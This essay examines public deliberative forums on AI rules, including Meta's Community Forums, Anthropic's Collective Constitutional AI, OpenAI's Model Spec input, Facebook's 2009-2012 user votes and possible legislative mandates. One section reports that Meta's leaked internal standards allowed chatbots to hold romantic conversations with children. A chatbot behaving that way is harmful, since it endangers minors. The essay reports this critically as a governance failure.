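Many participants still could not answer some factual questions about AI when they gave their final opinions. After the weekend, 60 per cent of participants in Germany, 50 per cent in the United States, 46 per cent in Spain and 33 per cent in Brazil could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to state something false as if it were true). These shares had risen by between 7 and 21 points. Fewer than half in each country could identify the kind of data that developers use to train language models. Some questions offered several partly correct answers, so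 a wrong answer did not always mean ignorance. People can have a view on chatbot romance without knowing about training data, but that knowledge would help them judge proposals about sources and bias.

When Chang and colleagues write about a social contract, they are referring to the issues and not to the participants' answers, so they do not quite claim that 1,545 people agreed on a contract for everyone. It is still a strange description of the event, because a contract needs at least two parties who commit to something. The participants answered a survey, and Meta promised to consider their answers.

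### What the discussion added

Meta could have asked the same questions in an ordinary poll for less money. To measure what the discussion added, Chang and colleagues compared how much participants' answers changed between the two surveys with how much the control group's did. The difference was statistically significant for 11 of 36 proposals in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States, or 30 of 144 comparisons, when about seven would be expected by chance. The discussion did change minds, but it had no measurable effect on most proposals, and only two of the differences exceeded one point on the ten-point scale.

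The clearest effect was on views about privacy. Compared with the controls, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became more opposed to letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and more supportive of letting them do so if the user knew and could see and delete the history. A poll would have found that most people already preferred the version with safeguards, but not how much stronger that preference became after they heard the arguments.

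Discussion barely changed opinions on limiting chatbots to companionship. Support for the limit ranged from 68 to 78 per cent before the weekend and from 73 to 78 per cent afterwards. The only significant effect was in Germany, where support fell slightly relative to the control group. Meta therefore did not need a forum to learn that most people in these countries disliked the idea of romantic chatbots, though Chang and colleagues argue, fairly, that it is also worth knowing which opinions survive counter-arguments.

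### What Meta says it changed

Meta's most specific claim is that the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in the company's decision to add *mute assist*, a form of automatic speech detection for public virtual worlds, to the tools for people who build worlds on its Horizon platform. Users can see this feature, but creators choose it from a catalogue of tools, so by Meta's account it is an option rather than a rule for every world.

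According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum informed the company's strategy on what chatbots may remember about users and guided features, such as notifications, that tell users what an AI system is doing. Meta also reports that the forum helped a team of designers and product experts decide that AI agents should have a more neutral style by default.

Meta cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. This only partly fits the results. Between 74 and 84 per cent supported such use, but Meta's summary of the consensus leaves out access and deletion rights, which became more popular through discussion. Meta does mention elsewhere that people wanted controls.

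Between 66 and 73 per cent of participants also supported the neutral default, under which chatbots are predictable and inoffensive. Their views on this proposal changed no more than the control group's did, so Meta would have got the same advice from a poll.

Outsiders cannot check how much the forum's results influenced Meta's decisions. Meta uses words such as "informed", "guided" and "helped", which could apply even if the results had little effect. It does not say what it would have done without the forum, or name a result it considered and rejected. Its criteria for choosing topics make the influence even harder to trace, because a topic must cover a whole category of decisions rather than a single product. Meta says it deliberately asked about basic values in 2023 so that it could return to the answers later and apply them to many decisions.

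That plan assumes that people's opinions stay the same. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares results from several forums in which it asked participants whether AI has a positive effect on their lives. Before discussion, 49.8 per cent of Americans in the 2023 sample thought so, compared with 38.2 per cent in the 2025 sample on wearables. After discussion, the figures were 54.4 and 47.2 per cent. (The lab reports the difference between the two samples after discussion as 9.7 points, but its own figures give 7.2.) The samples were made up of different people, which may explain some of the change. The decline is still a reason to doubt that a company can apply opinions from October 2023 to products it designs in 2027.

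In the same table, the share of people who thought AI was good for them rose after the forum in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, by between 1 and 12 points. Participants may simply have learned about uses that appealed to them. But a company whose forums reliably make participants like its products more benefits from holding them, whether or not it acts on the results. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that worked on the 2023 event, participants also urged technology companies to keep holding forums, which is the request Meta has most clearly met.

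There is less evidence that companies acted on the industry-wide forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports what participants thought but names no decision that changed. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which she described as already her company's key focus areas. That may well be true, but a result that confirms what a company was already doing is poor evidence that the forum influenced it. Sharing a forum among six companies also spreads the responsibility for responding to it, since each can say that the findings are for the industry.

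The wearables forum, which is not on Meta's list, offers a more definite test. Participants considered how much AI glasses should do without being told. After discussion, 85.5 per cent of the Americans agreed that the wearer should control when the AI processes the surroundings, and that it should record only when directed to. Only 16 per cent supported glasses that are always processing and decide when to record, while 73 per cent opposed them. Some participants wanted exceptions, such as for emergencies or for blind users who could not keep granting permission. If Meta later sells glasses that record without being directed to, anyone can compare the product with these figures.

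Participants also said who should decide how people may use the glasses in public, and could support more than one answer. Leaving it to the wearers had 67.9 per cent support, governments 38.9 per cent and companies 23.9 per cent, while 63 per cent opposed letting companies decide. In workplaces and schools, 80 per cent wanted the workplace or school to decide. Because the question was about how wearers behave and not how the AI behaves, the result is weak evidence that participants opposed Meta writing its own AI rules. It does suggest that most of them did not trust companies to decide how the glasses may be used in public.

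Meta could easily accept the results on memory, notices and neutral defaults. The 2023 forum produced a result that Meta could adopt only by giving something up, which is a better test of whether the company acts on forum results.

### Romantic chatbots and the internal rules

Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (August 2025) described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the report, as quoted by Willison (2025), the document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules, which were in force but which outsiders had not seen before, allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to Reuters' text in Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its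 chief ethicist, had approved the document.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It also called their inclusion an error, according to Senator Markey's complaint to the company, *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*. Another senator, Hawley (2025), ordered Meta to preserve its records so that Congress could investigate (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

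The forum's participants were all adults, so nobody asked them specifically about children, but its companionship proposal made no exception for any age group. A rule that allows romance with children therefore allows something the proposal forbids, and hardly anyone would defend such a rule. Stanford published the result in April 2024. Sixteen months later, Meta's internal rules still conflicted with a view that about three-quarters of participants held in every country.

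The forum did not bind Meta, and Meta had never said that it would. The public record does not show why the company's rules diverged from the forum's result. Stanford's report may never have reached the people who wrote the standards, or they may have seen it and given more weight to something else. They could also have found support in the same survey, where most Brazilians also favoured letting users do as they wished within the law. Or the passage may have been a mistake, as Meta said, that several departments failed to catch. In its account of the forum's influence, updated in March 2026, Meta says that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy, but it does not mention the companionship proposal.

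Each explanation would call for a different remedy. A company that loses track of results needs someone whose job is to compare them with its rules. A company that overrides them could give its reasons in public. If the problem is careless drafting, publishing the rules would let outsiders find the mistakes, as the leak did here. Meta removed the passages in the same month that Reuters asked about them, though the forum's result had been public for well over a year. This is only one case, and a scandal about children would move any company to act, but it fits the view of Young's activist that public embarrassment can achieve what taking part in official consultations does not.

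An adviser to OpenAI's grant programme for public input had watched Meta's early forums from the inside. In an essay carried by The Living Library, he called the process a valuable proof of concept for democratic governance across borders. But he thought it would have to be more open and give participants more power before it was truly democratic. The episode of the internal rules supports him on both points.

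### Anthropic's publicly written constitution

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic used the public's answers directly to train a model, which Meta did not do with the results of its forums.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, set out to replace the list of principles Anthropic had written for its models with one written by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited about 1,000 Americans chosen to resemble the adult population. On the website Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about what an AI system should do, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements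 and cast 38,252 votes. They did not discuss the statements with one another or hear from experts, so this was not a sampled forum in the full sense.

The researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped similar ones by hand, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result, according to *C3AI* (2025), a later study of AI constitutions. Four people did the rewriting, two from each organisation. About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartial, balanced answers and on making the system accessible to people with particular needs.

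Huang and colleagues then compared the model with another that differed only in using Anthropic's principles. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The model using the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age, disability and religion.

*C3AI* points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. A principle could win a large majority and have no noticeable effect on the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but warns that the method amounts to a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. A statement that matters a great deal to a small group could lose to one that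 everybody mildly likes. The participants were also all Americans, although Anthropic offers its models far beyond the United States.

The publicly informed model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public's. But in the March 2024 documentation for its Claude 3 models, the company said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it actually used. That principle protects a minority, which makes the worry about majorities look a little less serious in this instance. Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with the much longer constitution that its staff published in 2026.

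### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI surveyed the public to find disagreements with the Model Spec, its rules for its models. It compared participants' rankings of sample answers with what the Model Spec would favour. The survey followed smaller pilot studies, which OpenAI had described in February, in which around 1,000 people reviewed the behaviour of its models, read proposed rules and commented on them.

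OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the Model Spec, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 per cent. That average could mean that people differed from the Model Spec a little on everything, or that they accepted nearly all of it and rejected one important rule outright. Participants also chose among answers they were shown, so someone who thought that the chatbot should not take part in a certain kind of conversation could say so only if one of the answers was a refusal.

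OpenAI adopted amendments based on the disagreements, including new guidance on political content. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, it set some of the other proposals aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. A company that says it cannot yet carry out a proposal has accepted the public's view, at least in theory, and people can ask again next year. When it rejects a proposal on principle, it has put its own judgment above the public's, and the participants cannot appeal.

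Public input led OpenAI to change parts of the Model Spec, the text it trains its models to follow, in August 2025. It is harder to tell whether the models then behaved differently. OpenAI had admitted that February that its models still had significant room for improvement in following the document.

OpenAI opened its account with the claim that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as part of an effort to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. The process OpenAI ran doesn't live up to this language. About 1,000 people influenced some passages, subject to the company's own reviewers, which is a real achievement but far from control by humanity.

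When OpenAI launched its grants for public input in 2023, it said they would complement government regulation, not replace it. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* reports that Meta takes the same view of its forums.

Meta's participants had briefings, experts and a weekend of discussion, yet their answers are the hardest to find in any rule. OpenAI's and Anthropic's participants never talked to one another, but their contributions ended up in particular sentences of a rulebook. Part of the reason is the form of the question. A company can easily turn a ranking of two answers to the same prompt, or a vote on a one-line principle, into a rule, while a percentage in favour of transparency leaves it most of the drafting. A deliberative poll could instead ask its participants about the wording of an actual rule. The other part of the reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic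 publish their main rules. OpenAI also released its survey data, so outsiders can look for disagreements that it chose not to act on. People could compare the results of Meta's forum with its rules for romantic chatbots only because somebody leaked the rules.

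## Which AI rules a forum could settle, and on what conditions

Meta could have avoided the clash between its 2023 forum and its leaked rules by promising to follow the forum on romance. Critics could then have held the company to that promise, but it would not have satisfied anyone who denies that 1,545 volunteers can decide for other people. To settle a rule, a forum must meet the demands of camps that agree on little else, and together those demands amount to five conditions.

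### What each side would ask of a forum

The forum needs a mandate, meaning that someone entitled to make the rule has handed it the decision. Lafont and Abiri both insist on this, Lafont because people outside a forum have no control over its members, and Abiri because a rulebook needs a political community behind it. According to the Noema magazine essay *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to run a global deliberation, because their systems could put one question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week. That reach may well make them better equipped, but it does not entitle them to run the deliberation.

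The sample also has to match the people the rule reaches. Defenders of strong forums depend on this more than anyone, because they claim that the sample can stand in for everybody else, and it can't stand in for people the organisers could not have picked. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future. To meet this condition, they would have to specify who "we" are.

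Young and Pateman would demand an agenda that lets members reject the product itself and not just one version of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many American state leaders work out how to introduce an AI system before deciding whether to use it at all. Frazier would open the agenda of his citizens' council by letting any group with 100,000 signatures submit a model constitution. But the council has to choose three of the submitted texts, and his sketch does not let it decide that none of them is good enough for the government to buy.

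The forum's conclusions must either bind the convenor or oblige it to respond with reasons. Pateman would accept only a real share in the decision, while Lafont would prefer a reasoned response, because everyone outside the forum can then argue with the reasons. Reasons may also help the losers accept a result. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, presented 181 online workers with decisions that went against their own views on matters such as the minimum wage. Those who could explore recordings of other people describing the experiences behind their opinions rated the decisions as more legitimate. The study is evidence about legitimacy only in the sociological sense, and its participants had nothing at stake in the outcome. A company could use moving testimony to win acceptance for a rule it had no right to make.

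Finally, people must be able to contest the rule later and get it changed. Mouffe demands this most strongly, but Lafont and Abiri want it too, and it is the most that anyone can offer people born after the forum meets. Kyi and colleagues similarly hold that people should be able to adjust or withdraw their consent. A forum that meets once cannot contest its rule later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation and should look at lasting publics. A forum's rule needs such a public, such as a users' union or an active press, to notice when the rule goes wrong.

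A company could meet four of the conditions on its own by recruiting a proper sample, including refusal as an option in the vote, binding itself to the result and reopening the rule every year. It cannot give itself a mandate from people who never gave it any power, though how much this matters depends on the rule.

### Four rules and twelve verdicts

Most of the theorists were not writing about chatbots, so the verdicts below extend their arguments to cases they did not discuss.

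| Rule | A good sample can decide | A forum can only advise | Forums narrow dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot memory that users can switch off | Yes | Yes, because the user keeps the last word | Yes, if members may also reject storing conversations at all |
| A limit on romantic role-play | Yes, in the countries sampled | No, a legislature should decide | Only provisionally, and not in a forum run by a company that profits |
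| Sources on contested politics | General standards only | No, and a government should not choose them either | No |
| Release of a system that could cause mass harm | Yes, through a world assembly | No, only states acting together | A forum may delay a release but not permit one |

The forum's task on memory is to decide whether it is on or off by default. Defenders can easily justify this role because large majorities in the 2023 forum supported memory that users know about and can delete. The mandate objection has little force here, since users who dislike the default can quickly change it without deferring to anyone. Pateman would think that setting a default gives participants a very small share of power.

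The switch offers less control than it seems to, though. A user may have told the chatbot about her sister's illness, and the sister has no setting to change. Kyi and colleagues give such connections between people's data as a reason to make decisions about it collectively. They also point out that consent notices don't cover later reuse, such as training a new model on old conversations. A forum of users could settle the default, but a rule on training would need a sample that included the people whom users talk about.

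An adult who wants a romantic chatbot could have a switch too. But the people most likely to turn the protection off may be those whose judgment is in doubt, such as a lonely person or a teenager who has lied about his age. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, agree that individuals should make most choices about their own use of AI. They make an exception where people's choices in the moment differ sharply from what they would choose on reflection, and companionship may be such a case. If it is, defenders of the rule could rely on the three-quarters majorities of 2023, at least for adults in those four countries.

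Critics who want forums only to advise would object that the limit overrides an adult who has thought about it and still wants the companion. They would rather have lawmakers decide, and some lawmakers have begun to. According to Providence Business News' *What Rhode Island lawmakers did* (2026), a 2026 Rhode Island law requires companion platforms to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users routinely that they are not talking to a human. The law as reported stops well short of banning romance. A forum's majority would be a good argument for going further, and voters could punish the lawmakers who did.

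A company that sells companionship has an interest in the forum's answer, so the third camp would want somebody else to run the forum. A new limit can also hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues list large changes to models that many people depend on emotionally among the decisions a company might have to share. This risk to existing users is a reason for transition periods and an early review, and it means they should have a voice in the forum even though they are a minority of the public.

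A rule on which sources a chatbot treats as authoritative affects even people who never use it, so they cannot avoid its effects by opting out. Suppose a candidate leads an election 51 to 49, a fifth of voters ask a chatbot about the candidates, and the choice of sources moves one in ten of those voters from the leader to her rival. Two percent of all voters then switch, and the rival wins 51 to 49.

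Defenders could claim a forum's support for a general standard, such as setting out the main rival accounts of a disputed fact. Their claim would be weaker for a list of trusted newspapers, because the majority would then choose the sources from which everyone learns about the minority. The advisory camp would usually leave the decision to parliament, but then the governing party would influence what voters read about it before the next election. An independent regulator would be safer, with the forum's findings available to any group that the sources misdescribe. Mouffe would object to any such list, because calling a source authoritative on a contested question treats the question as settled. She would presumably prefer several chatbots that took sides openly, although people might then mostly use the one that agreed with them.

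The last rule concerns a system that could, for example, help someone start an epidemic. Releasing it puts at risk people who have never heard of the developer, so the defenders' case for including everyone is strongest here. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compare the race between AI companies, and between Washington and Beijing, to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch the stag only together, and each leaves to chase a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. On this view the rivals would slow down without being forced if they had assurance about each other, which takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. An assembly that no company or government controls might reassure a rival government in a way that evaluators brought in by the companies, who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot.

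The comparison to a stag hunt holds only if every party would rather slow down together than win. A government that expected a lead to be decisive would race ahead however much it trusted the others. Forum members would also depend on estimates they could not check. If experts put the chance that a release kills ten million people between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, expected deaths range from 100 to 10,000. Members can judge what risk is worth running for the system's benefits, but they can't learn which estimate is right by talking to one another.

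The advisory camp would leave the decision to governments, which have the power to stop a developer, and give forums narrower jobs. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is little time to deliberate, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Young's activist would add that a forum on how to release a system safely has already accepted that it will be released.

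Mouffe demands that the losers of a decision be able to try again, which they can't do if an AI release kills them. This objection applies only when a forum approves a release. If the forum wrongly rejects one, the developer can release the system next year. Delay has drawbacks, since people may miss a treatment the system would have found, and a competitor may release something similar anyway. Still, a critic who would never let a forum permit a release could reasonably let it postpone one.

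### Why the verdicts diverge

A forum needs much less of a mandate to set rules on memory, because users can switch the feature off and so nobody imposes the result on them. That freedom protects users less in the case of romance, and it doesn't protect them in the case of political sources, because other people's chatbots also affect the vote. The developer can at least change the sources later, so mistakes last a few years rather than forever. Later revision can't remedy a catastrophic release, so a rule on such releases would need a mandate from everybody at risk.

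Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a company to give up a decision is stronger when the decision burdens third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are big enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. Releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe meets all three conditions, while choosing the default setting for an AI's memory barely meets any. These conditions are good reasons to take a decision away from the company, but not to give it to a forum the company convened. Such a forum is the worst substitute on the rules the company should least decide alone.

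### How a company could be bound

Even for memory or romance, a forum can settle a rule only if the company cannot reverse it at will. A public promise is the weakest commitment, since a company that breaks one usually suffers only embarrassment. A board resolution is a little firmer, but the next board can repeal it. A company could write the forum's powers into its charter, or sign a contract with an independent body that could sue if the company ignored a result. Governments can add pressure by making compliance a condition of their contracts, as Frazier suggests, or of a licence.

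Ovadya and colleagues distinguish between binding a company legally and binding it technically. Both are necessary, because a contract without loopholes achieves little if the developer cannot get its model to follow the rule. Any sensible contract would also make exceptions for forum decisions that break the law or that engineers can't carry out. The company should not judge whether an exception applies, or write one so broad that it covers nearly every case.

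### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

In February 2009, after a change to its terms of service caused an outcry, Facebook offered its users votes on its policies. Facebook (2009) promised that a result would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. The votes would not cover the timing and rollout of products. Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International praised the move but warned that "the devil will be in the detail".

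*A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, reports that after the first vote, Facebook put a proposal to its users only if it attracted 7,000 comments, and two out of eleven did. Users could only accept or reject each document as a whole.

| Vote | Proposal | Result | Turnout | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New governing documents, including the voting system | 74 per cent in favour | Under 0.4 per cent | Adopted it |
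| June 2012 | Changes to the terms and data policy | 87 per cent against | About 0.04 per cent | Adopted it |
| December 2012 | Further changes, including an end to voting | 88 per cent against | About 0.06 per cent | Adopted it |

None of the results was binding, but after the first vote Facebook adopted the documents anyway and said it would consider a lower threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. The threshold was still 30 per cent when Facebook (2012) announced the June vote, although the site had grown from 200 million users to more than 900 million. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had helped gather the comments that forced that vote, and 342,632 people took part, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*.

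In November 2012 Facebook proposed abolishing user votes, as DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) reported. The proposal went to a vote under the existing rules, and 589,141 of the 668,872 people who took part wanted to keep the old documents, which included the right to vote. The result would have been binding only if some 317 million more people had voted.

In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) wrote on Facebook's behalf that the company had made substantial efforts to inform users by email and in their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues found users complaining that the emails had gone to spam or that they had heard of the vote only after it closed. Engelmann and colleagues also point out that Facebook ran an experiment during the 2010 American elections, in which messages on the site to 61 million people raised turnout, but did not use such effective measures for its own votes.

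Facebook had a point, because two-thirds of a million volunteers are a poor guide to what a billion people want, however large their majority, and no company should let a small organised group write its policies. A sampled forum would have dealt with this. If 88 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen users had opposed the change, the margin of error would have been about two points, and Facebook could have learned what its users thought without hundreds of millions of voters.

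Sampling would not have fixed the scheme's other problems. Facebook wrote the rules, chose the threshold and ran the election, and after all three votes it did what it had proposed. It could also end the scheme by following the scheme's own procedure. A company's commitment to a forum on chatbot romance would be equally fragile if the company could abolish the forum through an ordinary vote or a missed quorum. Someone outside the company has to hold the power to release it from that commitment.

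### Six levels of shared power

The "Democracy Levels" framework by Ovadya and colleagues can be used to grade such promises. Inspired by the scale for self-driving cars, it measures how far decision-making power has shifted from whoever originally held it to a democratic process. It could be applied to decisions about romantic chatbots.

At level 0, company staff write the rule alone. At level 1, they choose when to consult a forum, what to ask it, and how to use the answer. At level 2, the forum produces a complete rule, which the company adopts unless it vetoes or amends it on grounds fixed beforehand. At level 3, the company loses the veto and can refuse only what is impossible or outside the forum's task. At level 4, it commits in advance to holding a binding forum whenever some event occurs, such as the launch of a new model. At level 5, it also gives up control over when and how forums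 meet to a set of bodies that check one another.

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's AI forums at level 1. Meta's own account supports this rating, since the company picks each topic and uses the results to "inform" its decisions. Two members of the team worked at Meta's research lab, so the low rating did not come from a competitor. The team also places Anthropic's publicly written constitution at level 1. It would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how to accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, though it was not designed to represent the public.

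To reach level 2, Meta would have to convene an assembly that writes a text, or poll people on finished wording.

Facebook's votes came close to level 4 on paper, because 7,000 comments triggered a vote that could bind the company, but the turnout threshold kept them at level 1 in practice. Anyone using the scale should therefore grade a promise by what the company does when it dislikes the result.

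A company can work at different levels for different decisions, which suits the four rules. A developer could reasonably accept level 3 for memory defaults this year and level 2 for limits on romance until a legislature acts, while asking forums only for advice on political sources. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels too fast, because a binding process with a poor sample or badly informed members commits the company to a bad decision.

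More seriously, the scale shows how much power a company has passed on, but not whether the company had any right to that power. Ovadya and colleagues do ask whether the public accepts a process as legitimate, but this is again legitimacy in the sociological sense. A high level on the scale is good evidence that the fourth condition holds, but not much evidence for the first.

### A task from a legislature or a treaty

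A legislature or treaty body could supply the missing mandate by giving a forum a defined task. Suppose a parliament told its AI regulator to convene a forum every two years on companion chatbots, with a ban among the options, and to adopt the result or explain to parliament why not. Courts could quash a result that exceeded the task, and a new majority could repeal the law. Lafont could accept this because elected politicians would still have the final say. Landemore's side would get a forum whose results the regulator could not ignore. Pateman would want the two-year cycle in the statute so that no minister could drop it, and Mouffe would want an opposition party campaigning against whatever the forum decided.

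Public bodies can already run such forums across borders. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, European Union institutions have held ten citizens' panels with about 2,000 randomly selected people from across the Union. The panels are advisory, but they are good evidence that people without a common language can deliberate under a public authority.

For AI, the nearest example from 2025 or 2026 seems to be Californian. On 21 May 2026 the state's governor ordered departments and agencies to incorporate "to the extent practicable" the findings of a public consultation on AI, jobs and the economy. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) explains that any Californian can answer questions online and volunteer for live discussions later. Participants therefore choose themselves at the start, as in Facebook's votes. The consultation also covers AI's effect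 on work, not how a chatbot should behave, and the agencies decide what is practicable. The order is a real but weak mandate to listen to the public, and it does not hand over any decision.

The United Nations has set up two bodies that could one day commission a forum. According to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, all 193 member states established a Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI opened in Geneva the following week. The panel's 40 members are researchers, not a sample of the public, and Finlay describes the dialogue's job as turning their evidence into direction for policymakers.

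Campaigners have been trying to include citizens in this process for some time. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) proposed several designs, including an independent global assembly chosen by lot and surrounded by community assemblies that anyone could organise. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that the permanent climate assembly then forming could take on AI. At the end of July 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for supporting citizens' deliberation at the next Global Dialogue, which suggests that governments had not yet given such deliberation a settled place there.

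This kind of mandate extends only as far as the authority of the body that gave it. But by California's own count, 33 of the 50 leading privately held AI companies are based there, so a rule made by a Californian forum could affect Kenyans who had no say in it, as a European law can. A treaty would cover more countries, but a developer might move to one that had not joined.

Separate national defaults can shrink this problem for memory and romance. They do much less for political sources that cross borders, and nothing for a release that could cause mass harm everywhere. An American forum with statutory power to hold back such a release would protect people in Nairobi without asking them, and few of them would resent it. But if the forum voted to allow the release, no American statute could entitle it to accept that risk on their behalf.
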